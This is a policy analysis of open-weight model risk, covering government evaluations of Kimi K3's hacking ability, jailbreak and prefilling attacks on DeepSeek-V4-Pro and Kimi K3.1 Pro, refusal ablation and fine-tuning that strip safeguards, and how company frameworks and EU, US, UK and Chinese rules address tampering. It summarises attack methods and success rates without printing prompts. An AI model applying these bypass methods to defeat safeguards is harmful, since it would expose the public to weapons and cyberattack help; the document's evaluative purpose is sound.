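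The two institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real security flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench average for the leading American models, and the other figures come from the institutes.

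| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Their simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker to follow.

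The institutes were measuring capability, so they tried to prevent refusals by testing the American models with external safeguards switched off. They did not need to do this with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. The attacker in this test only has to prompt the model, and can use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at the network.

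Refusal ablation would therefore have added little to these scores. Fine-tuning might have added more, because it can improve a model's skills. Training gpt-oss on hacking barely helped when OpenAI tried it, but that model was far less capable than Kimi K3 and could not get through even a small simulated network. The institutes call their assessment preliminary, and they did not test a version of Kimi K3 with further training.

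Testers who use the published weights have more freedom. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, written for the small auditing firm Anzen Research, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's own service with a copy hosted by another company. Moonshot's service had a filter and the model reasoned before answering, while the copy had no filter and Agarwal switched its reasoning off. Because both things changed at once, it is hard to tell how much of any difference in the results was due to the filter. To measure a safeguard's effect, a tester has to remove only that safeguard.

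### Attacks that need no weights

FAR.AI's tests assume an attacker with little skill. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official online service and never ran the model themselves. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three attacks on requests about hacking, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. One attack also used the system message, which contains an application developer's standing instructions to the model, and another used both the system message and prefilling.

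| What the attacker controls | Time the attack takes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| The prompt and the system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| The prompt, the system message and the opening of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

More access did not help, because the simplest attack already worked every time. Struppek and colleagues used a prompt that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. They used it unchanged, and a beginner could copy it just as easily. They developed the other two attacks themselves, so the times for those attacks are for specialists, and a beginner might need longer.

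An activation edit could hardly have made DeepSeek-V4-Pro more compliant. Because ablation tends to do little damage, an edit could still have been useful if the prompts had made the answers worse, but the model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding under attack. The developer would therefore have learned almost nothing new about whether this model's refusals held if it had tested activation edits.

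Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training but kept general coding tasks. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing two versions of the model on an internal test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The models had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the hacking data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version for release solved 81.0%. Maier points out that the second figure is still high for a model that anyone will be able to download.

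An attacker could try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning the model on similar data. We can roughly estimate the gain from Moonshot's comparison: replacing exactly what the company had removed would recover 9.5 points on this test, and better data could recover more. Maier's account of the launch does not mention Moonshot trying to retrain the model this way.

The released model can still do most of these tasks, so its refusals matter a good deal. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested them for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, but with up to 99.4% of requests when they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. This method worked in every subject they tested and did not involve editing the model's activations or weights.

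Kuo and colleagues had much less success when they prefilled one fixed opening on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The difference could be due to the model, the opening, or both. A developer who tries one opening and sees little effect therefore has weak evidence that prefilling will not work.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found no general-purpose jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

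Such an estimate would be less informative for an open-weight model if it came only from prompt attacks. Anyone with the weights can choose the cheapest method available, including ablation, which costs a few dollars. A free program could still remove the refusals of an open-weight model that resists $14,000 worth of prompt attacks.

### The ordinary downloader

The attackers in these tests differ most in access and money. The table shows what each developer or tester assumed, as far as they describe it.

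| Test | Access | Skill | Budget | Refusals and other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Weights, used for further training | Expert | Seven figures in dollars | Trained away |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling fine-tuning study | Weights, used for further training | Not stated in its post | Not stated in its post | Trained away |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | The hosted model | No skill at getting past refusals | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the network | On, but did not stop the model |
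| Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | An online service that allows prefilling | Low | 15 to 150 minutes of work | On |
| Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Control over how the answer begins | Enough to reuse a short text | Little once the text exists | On |

The table has no row for someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals with a free program, spending a few dollars at most. The survey by 10a Labs found that this kind of tampering is common. Thinking Machines' helpful-only versions are closest to the model that person would end up with, although the company made them by a different method.

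Some of the results still apply to the ordinary downloader who edits the model. OpenAI's attacker could do nearly everything this downloader can and much more, so if gpt-oss stayed below High after expert training, it would very probably stay below High after ablation. FAR.AI's attackers could do less than the downloader, who can use the same prompts and also edit the model, so refusals that fail against them would also fail against the downloader.

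A model's resistance to jailbreaks or prefilling doesn't show that its refusals would survive further training or ablation. The released gpt-oss stayed within OpenAI's policies in about 98% to 99% of answers to known jailbreaks, yet further training removed nearly all of its refusals. Similarly, if a future Kimi model withstood FAR.AI's prompts and prefilling, Moonshot would still have to test whether its refusals survived ablation.

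## What safety frameworks and official rules assume

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test new models for dangerous capabilities and to hold back any model whose risks are too high. A company can usually rewrite its own framework, but laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 turn some of these promises into legal duties. Governments also publish non-binding advice.

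Five things in these texts matter most for an open-weight release: whether developers measure capability with safeguards removed, whether they account for fine-tuning by others, whether they account for activation edits or other white-box attacks, how much skill and money they expect attackers to have, and whether a separate rule covers publishing the weights.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it opens new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version. OpenAI was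 still using the 2025 version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for hacking.

Under section 3.1, OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the best tools available. It adjusts the test to the access it expects attackers to have, and its one example of this is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

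The framework does not mention activation edits as an attack. Anyone with the weights can also edit the activations, so a test that matches the attacker's expected access should arguably cover edits to both, with fine-tuning as only one example. But OpenAI may consider fine-tuning enough, which would fit how it tested gpt-oss. The choice makes little difference to capability measurements as long as the test version refuses almost nothing.

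In Appendix C.1 of the framework, OpenAI lists activation steering, a form of activation editing, among the safeguards that could stop users from getting dangerous help. A company that runs its own model could steer every answer away from such help, but someone who downloads the model can leave out the steering code or steer in the opposite direction.

The appendix also lists ways to test these safeguards: red-teaming (attacks by experts or automated tools), counts of jailbreaks found in past deployments, bounties for new jailbreaks, and jailbreak benchmarks. The list, which OpenAI calls illustrative, doesn't include fine-tuning. So the framework's capability tests allow for an attacker who retrains the model, while its safeguard tests mostly suit one who types prompts. This makes sense for a closed model. For an open-weight model, it works only if the model stays below High, because the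 safeguards then don't have to hold. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss stayed below High.

An open-weight model that reached High would have to meet a stricter standard in the same appendix, which requires safeguards to deal with "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm". Refusal ablation is plausible and well known, so OpenAI could hardly claim to have met this standard without testing it. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument for a safeguard: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can neither monitor users nor choose them, so it would have to show that nobody can get the dangerous help from the model. Of the safeguards it lists for that purpose, only unlearning and data filtering aim to remove the dangerous knowledge itself.

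OpenAI's framework sets no separate capability threshold for publishing weights. Under section 3.2, publication is one of several changes that can require a new assessment if the existing reports on a model no longer apply. The framework also requires strong security for High models, including strict limits on who can access them, and makes no exception for models that OpenAI plans to publish. Read literally, these requirements would make it hard for OpenAI to release the weights of a High model without first changing the framework.

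OpenAI's framework treats attackers' skill differently depending on the subject. For biology, the High level refers to help for a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, while the Critical level includes help for an expert. Neither level specifies how good the attacker is at modifying models. A novice in biology may be a good programmer, or may download a copy that a good programmer has already modified. OpenAI says only that its tests should approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. The seven-figure budget in its gpt-oss study does not come from the framework.

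OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, so it has more legal weight than the Preparedness Framework, which describes OpenAI's own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. Section 2.5 ties safeguards to a model's "release and distribution strategy", but the sections on risk analysis and safeguards do not repeat the promise to fine-tune a model before publishing its weights. That promise is only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change more freely.

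### Google DeepMind's exception for open weights

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. For some risks, it also defines lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

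In Section 1.3.2, Google DeepMind addresses what a model could do without appropriate mitigations. Testers add "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", where scaffolding is software that lets the model use tools and work in several steps. Google DeepMind does not promise there to test a version that doesn't refuse requests or to fine-tune the model. "Other augmentations" could include both of these, as well as activation edits, but testers could also satisfy the wording with only better tools and more computing time.

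Google DeepMind describes the problem much more broadly in Section 2.1.1, where it writes that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into it or deployed with it, and so reach its critical capabilities. This description covers fine-tuning, refusal ablation and run-time edits without naming them. The company uses it as a reason to protect weights from theft.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security for models at each critical capability level, but the company can accept less security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks (sections 1.3.5 and 2.2). The framework gives no method for weighing them. This exception applies only to security, so the company must still find that its other safeguards have reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level.

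The framework fits open weights least well in its treatment of those other safeguards. Section 2.1.2 lists safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and fixing jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and bug bounties. Only the effects of training remain in a downloaded model. As an example of good evidence, Google DeepMind suggests that a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks may together show that attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards. For an open-weight model, that reasoning conflicts with section 2.1.1 unless the tests also include tampering. A reviewer could consider tampering under another item in section 2.1.2, the likelihood that someone will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards.

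The framework is also vague about releasing the weights of a previously closed model. Section 1.3.2 requires a new capability assessment when a later version has meaningful new abilities. Publishing the weights would not change the model's abilities, so that section alone would not require new tests. If the model had already reached a tracked or critical level for misuse, section 2.1.2 would still require a review of the remaining risk before release.

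For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind assumes attackers with low to medium resources. It does not specify a budget or how well such attackers can modify a model.

### Meta and NVIDIA

Meta's framework matters more since the company resumed publishing open weights in August 2026. Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

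Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI. Under section 2.1.2, Meta typically assesses a version of the model without safety mitigations. It also considers how the model's capabilities "might be enhanced", a phrase broad enough to include fine-tuning and activation edits. In section 2.2.1, which is narrower, Meta promises to measure the upper limit of risk with the tools and scaffolding available in the planned deployment. The examples in that section don't include changes to the model itself.

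Meta's threat scenarios in section 1.1 include governments and other actors, with both high and low skill. These categories are broader than OpenAI's novice and expert, which refer to knowledge of one scientific subject, but they don't separate people who can only run a model from people who can also alter one.

In section 2.2.2, Meta promises to update its published risk report promptly when a change, such as a move from closed to open release, materially alters its earlier assessment. The update could come after the release, though section 2.1.3 requires Meta to assess the remaining risk before any deployment. The reports should also describe how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities and what access they had. If Meta gives enough detail, outsiders will be able to tell whether testers tried to tamper with Muse Spark's activations.

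Meta says that the same standards apply to open, API and closed deployments. If this means that every release must meet the same level of remaining risk, the standard is harder for open-weight models to meet, because fewer safeguards still work after the weights are downloaded. If it means only that Meta runs the same tests on every release, those tests could miss the attacks that open weights make possible.

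NVIDIA publishes many open models but says that it was not developing frontier models when its framework took effect in August 2025. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard with the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA scores frequency from 1 to 4 and the other four items from 0.5 to 2. A higher detectability score means the hazard is harder to detect. The worst possible hazard scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, and the mildest scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. NVIDIA scores the hazard again after adding safeguards.

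Their worked example is a user who gets a model to produce disinformation with an adversarial prompt. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark reduce the score from 49 to 5. The figures are only illustrative, since no combination of the permitted scores gives 49 (the nearest is 48). NVIDIA can easily apply all three safeguards on a service it runs, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can skip the prompt filter and the rate limit, and can also remove the watermark if separate software adds it. Without the three safeguards, the score would return to 49.

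Elsewhere in the document, Simkin and colleagues write that there are fewer ways to reduce risk when a model is available for download. They distinguish downloadable files from online services, where NVIDIA can record use and restrict inputs and outputs. The example does not specify whether the model is downloadable. A team copying it might therefore count rate limiting as a safeguard for a downloadable model, although a team following the text closely would not.

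None of the provisions in the table names activation edits as an attack. Section numbers are in brackets.

| Framework | Capability without safeguards | Changes made by others | Expected attacker | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests a version with almost no refusals (3.1) | Fine-tuning, if the weights will be public (3.1) | Novice or expert in the subject | Can require a new assessment (3.2) |
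| Google DeepMind | Considers the risk without mitigations (1.3.2) | Removal of any safeguard, with no method named (2.1.1) | Low to medium resources, for weapons (2.2.1) | Can justify weaker security (1.3.5, 2.2) |
| Meta | Typically tests a version without mitigations (2.1.2) | Ways to enhance the model's capabilities (2.1.2) | State or non-state, high or low skill (1.1) | Updates the risk report (2.2.2) |
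| Simkin and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Scores hazards before and after safeguards | Adversarial prompts, in the worked example | No skill or budget in the example | Fewer safeguards available |

### A Chinese framework and Anthropic's closed models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework in 2025. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which it updated in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The method covers a model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible.

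Public weights would naturally count as part of the deployment environment, because they determine what an attacker can reach. The online summary of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists external malicious actors as the threat source for misuse. This category includes both someone who types prompts and someone who rewrites the weights. An assessor has to separate the two, because they can get very different results from the same model.

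METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published company policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, but in that version it said testers should assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. They should therefore test models without safety mechanisms and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning. Anthropic's capability tests thus assumed much the same attacker as OpenAI's do for a planned open release. However, an attacker would first have to steal Anthropic's weights, and Anthropic can spend money on making that harder.

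### EU law and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. Article 55 requires developers of these models to carry out adversarial testing whether or not they publish the weights, but it does not specify which attacks to try.

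The threshold leaves out many of the models that people modify most. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Article 55 does not require anyone to test a model below the threshold unless the European Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

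The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, so it was not bound by the Code, though the Act still applied.

Measure 5.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires safeguards to be robust enough under "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the company releases the model. Of these official texts, it comes closest to requiring a test of whether safeguards withstand tampering. The Code gives these two attacks only as examples, so the natural reading is that it also covers other realistic attacks, such as refusal ablation, which involves neither fine-tuning nor a jailbreak prompt.

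A company that tested only the two examples could miss a weakness like the one Kuo and colleagues found in the TAR defence, which held up much better against fine-tuning than against ablation. The company could reasonably say it had followed the wording of the Code, but a regulator could reasonably answer that the company had not shown its safeguards were robust.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories' capability tests to match the abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios, and it lists fine-tuning among the techniques. Appendix 3.4, which covers resources for testers, says evaluation teams should have access where appropriate to activations and to gradients, which show how small changes inside a model would affect its output. This access would let testers try activation edits, but the Code does not require them to. The Code's security duties end when the weights become public,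 because the weights can no longer be stolen.

EU rules also impose few duties on people who publish modified copies. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Refusal ablation uses a tiny fraction of that, so a person could remove a model's refusals and publish the result without becoming responsible for testing it under this rule. This leaves the original developer as the only one with a duty to anticipate the change.

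### US law, advice and voluntary tests

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers of such models mainly have to publish information about each new model and report serious incidents.

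SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which clearly includes publishing its weights. But the law lets the company choose how to test. A developer that promised in its framework to test refusal ablation before every open release would be legally bound to do so for as long as the promise remained, but skipping the test would not by itself break the law if the framework never mentioned ablation. OpenAI's decision to keep its fine-tuning promise out of the framework it wrote for SB 53 may therefore have legal consequences.

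SB 53 sets the scale of harm that companies must consider at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI uses this scale in its governance framework, but its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A modified open-weight model could therefore cause harm that counts under SB 53 but is too small for the Preparedness Framework to cover.

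US federal guidance is voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second public draft of its guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, revised partly to clarify how its advice applies to open models. The draft advises developers to consider that they can do little to stop people from sharing or modifying model weights once the weights are widely available. This advice supports more caution before release, but it doesn't establish which attacks a test should include. In 2024, the telecommunications agency NTIA, which is also part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks of widely available weights but not restricting the weights for the time being.

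In August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary arrangement under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported that it does not cover open-source models (*AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026)). The article summarises foreign news reports and does not quote the arrangement, so it is unclear whether the government excluded open models deliberately or simply made the arrangement with companies that mostly release closed ones. Government testers can still examine open models separately, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3 in July.

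The same article describes a good reason to include open models. A start-up called Abliteration began selling access to a modified version of GLM-5.3 a few weeks after Z.ai released the original. The company said it had removed the model's refusals by orthogonalisation, the same kind of direct weight edit as refusal ablation, while keeping its reasoning and programming abilities. The company still blocks some material, including text about child sexual abuse. 商傳媒 also reports that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. If the account of the August arrangement is right, a company could publish an open-weight model without going through the voluntary checks, and another could sell a version without refusals within weeks.

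### British and Chinese guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* is advice with no legal force, thresholds or required tests. It distinguishes removable safeguards from built-in ones and includes a warning about refusal training. But a developer who followed both points would give little credit to an output filter in an open release and would test refusals against tampering before relying on them.

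China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is also guidance, not law. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. One of its concerns is that defects in an open model can spread to the products other companies build on it, and worsen as they spread. This problem differs from deliberate tampering because evaluators could look for such defects in the model as released, without changing it first. The commentary also notes that the Chinese government has generally supported open-source models, so the framework's warning should not be read as a move towards banning them.

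| Official text | Legal force | Provision most relevant to modified models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, open or closed (Article 55) |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | Safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (Measure 5.1) |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers must follow the framework they publish |
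| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary | Developers can't easily reverse the release of weights |
| UK AISI's advice on open weights | Voluntary | Distinguishes safeguards that users can easily remove |
| China's framework 2.0 | Guidance | Defects in open models can spread to other products |

### Safeguards that a downloader can remove

Most of these texts let a developer release a dangerous model if safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The developer estimates how much harm the model could do without safeguards, subtracts what the safeguards prevent, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For an open-weight model, this calculation underestimates the risk if it includes safeguards that an attacker can switch off.

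Suppose a model is capable enough to be dangerous and refuses 99% of harmful requests. A developer who counts those refusals in full would expect 1% of requests to succeed. Now suppose that 10% of harmful requests go to modified copies, which comply 98% of the time. The overall share that succeeds is

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.98) = 0.107

This is almost 11%, more than ten times the developer's estimate, even though nine in ten requests still go to the original model. The figures are invented, though Dombrowski and colleagues measured 98% compliance in one ablated model. People who use the modified model are also likely to be more determined than other users, so their 10% share of requests probably understates their share of the risk.

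Refusals still prevent some harm in this example, because a casual user who downloads the original model and gives up after a refusal gets no help. Refusals therefore deserve partial credit. How much depends on how many attackers would use a modified copy, which developers can't observe once the weights are public.

Safeguards outside the model are even less dependable in an open release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protecting its models through alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off computer environment that limits what it can affect), blocking and monitoring. Only the results of alignment training are stored in the weights, so the other three safeguards protect the public only while OpenAI runs the model.

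The gap is clearest for harmful manipulation, such as political influence campaigns. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that monitoring after deployment may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, where the company can look for coordinated campaigns. If OpenAI applied the same approach to an open-weight model, it would do little testing before release and could not monitor use afterwards.

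As worded, most frameworks would allow a company to leave such safeguards out of its risk calculation. Google DeepMind considers whether attackers could deactivate a safeguard, OpenAI requires safeguards to address every plausible known route to severe harm, and signatories of the EU Code have to consider how they release the model. But each text leaves the company to decide how this applies to open weights. A company could also follow the examples in its own framework, report a high refusal rate and strong resistance to jailbreaks, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

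Adding the word "activations" to these texts would fix only part of this problem. A rule that required testing refusal ablation, either at run time or in the weights, would cover the cheapest known way to remove refusals, which a rule that mentioned only fine-tuning might not cover. Conditional edits would need a separate mention, and a regulator would have little evidence on how much they add.

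## Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

A developer can accept that people will remove a model's safeguards and still have a case for publishing it. If attackers can already download and modify an equally capable model, withholding the new one may protect nobody. The result of this marginal-risk argument depends on which existing models the developer compares it with, and on whether testers have tampered with those models too.

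### Where the argument comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to explain why researchers disagreed so much about the dangers of open models. They found that earlier studies had each covered different parts of the problem, and that most had not established how much open models added to existing risks. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but this adds little if the same information is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for a full assessment:

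1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Only one of the seven studies they checked covered all six. Their own preliminary analyses found a low marginal risk from automated tools for finding software flaws, which attackers and defenders had both used for years, and a considerable one from sexual images of real people made without consent. The finding about software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find such flaws, but open models have since become much better at it.

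Kapoor and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open. A developer could compare an open release with the world as it is, or with an alternative such as offering the same model only through an online service. They caution against assuming the online service would be safe, because its safeguards can fail too. They also say their framework is not enough for a release decision, since it has no way to weigh added risks against added benefits and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of.

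In its July 2024 report, NTIA turned the idea into three conditions. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risks from similar models with closed weights, from other technologies and less capable AI models, and from weights that are already public. The agency was considering government restrictions, which work best on weights that developers have not yet released. It added that few risks could be shown to meet all three conditions, because most research examines released models. It also warned that distributing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

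### How developers and frameworks use it now

OpenAI applied this argument to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave more weight to "differential harm", meaning the change from existing technology, than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. That could also be a reason to give more weight to total risk, since a developer that can't correct a mistake has more cause to worry about all the harm a model could do. OpenAI did consider total risk too, by checking gpt-oss against its High threshold.

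Thinking Machines writes that its decision on Inkling mainly concerned whether the weights would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models. Both companies therefore relied heavily on comparisons with other open models.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, instead compare open models with the best closed ones. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed that level, standardised tests for those that match it, and simplified tests for those well below it. Unlike the company frameworks described earlier, this one lists changes to activations among the tampering attacks that testers should simulate before release. But its section on marginal risk does not specify whether testers should also tamper with the comparison models.

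Using the closed frontier as the baseline can make a large difference. In the British and American tests described earlier, Kimi K3 was well below the closed frontier at writing exploits but, according to The Decoder, set a new high for open-weight models. The comparison with closed models suggests simplified testing, while the comparison with other open models suggests the opposite. A breakthrough at a closed company could also change an open model's category, even if the model itself stayed the same, because every open model would then be further behind the frontier.

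Tse and colleagues would also suspend the release of any model that crosses fixed "red lines", and they would allow a full release without special measures only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and modified copies. For a model like GLM-5.3, these rules matter more than the testing tiers. Z.ai has a commercial interest in where the tiers fall because it publishes models that are less capable than the best closed models.

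Some frameworks written mainly for closed models also refer to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had a similar option, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

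OpenAI's last condition is hard to apply to open-weight models. Two models may refuse at very different rates as released but comply equally often after refusal ablation, so OpenAI would have to tamper with both to find out which model's safeguards protected more.

### Four comparisons of the same two models

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a new model scores 20 points on a test of dangerous ability as released and 60 after tampering, while the strongest existing open model scores 40 and 58. The table gives the new model's score minus the existing model's.

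| | Existing model as released (40) | Existing model after tampering (58) |
|---|---|---|
| New model as released (20) | −20 | −38 |
| New model after tampering (60) | +20 | +2 |

Comparing the two models as released gives −20, so the new model looks safer. This is right for people who never modify a model. Comparing the tampered new model with the released existing one gives +20, but it assumes an attacker who would tamper with the new model but not the existing one. If the attacker can tamper with both, the new model adds 2 points. The −38 comes from comparing the new model at its safest with the existing one at its most dangerous, so it is of little use for a release decision.

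Let *N* and *N*′ be the new model's scores before and after tampering, and *E* and *E*′ the existing model's. Then

*N*′ − *E* = (*N*′ − *E*′) + (*E*′ − *E*)

With the numbers above, this is 20 = 2 + 18. The 18 points are what tampering adds to the existing model's score, so attackers could already gain them before the new release. An attacker can always use the existing model without tampering, so the best score they can get from it is never lower than its released score. The tampered-against-released figure is therefore a cautious estimate. It may overstate what the new model adds but should not understate it, as long as testers have tampered with the new model thoroughly.

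The released-against-released figure has no such property:

*N* − *E* = (*N*′ − *E*′) − (*N*′ − *N*) + (*E*′ − *E*)

In this example, the result is 2 − 40 + 18 = −20. The 40 is the ability that the new model's safeguards hide until someone removes them. A developer could make the result look even better by training the model to refuse more, even if a free program could undo all that training.

Comparing two tampered models is fairest, but testers must put equal effort into attacking both. If they had used only light fine-tuning on the new model and it had scored 55 instead of 60, the difference would be 55 − 58 = −3, and they would conclude that the release added no risk. Missing an attack doesn't change the difference if the attack would have raised both scores equally. For example, if an activation edit would have added 5 points to both models, the scores would be 65 and 63, and the difference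 would still be 2.

An activation-level test can therefore change a marginal-risk estimate only if it raises one model's score more than the other's. Such a difference is plausible, because Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the same refusal ablation worked very well on some models and hardly at all on others. Developers who use such a test should also run it on the comparison models, or the extra testing will make their own model look worse by comparison.

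### Two releases, compared

Wallace and colleagues compared their maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune the rivals or give them the same browsing tools, so they say their results underestimate the worst those models could do. Most of their comparison is between a tampered model and models as released, like the +20 in the example, but on the questions about biological threats they used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past the rivals' refusals. They also tested a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing would help an open model.

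Even so, the retrained gpt-oss had only a small lead in biology:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open rivals |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting failed experiments | Clearly ahead of all three |

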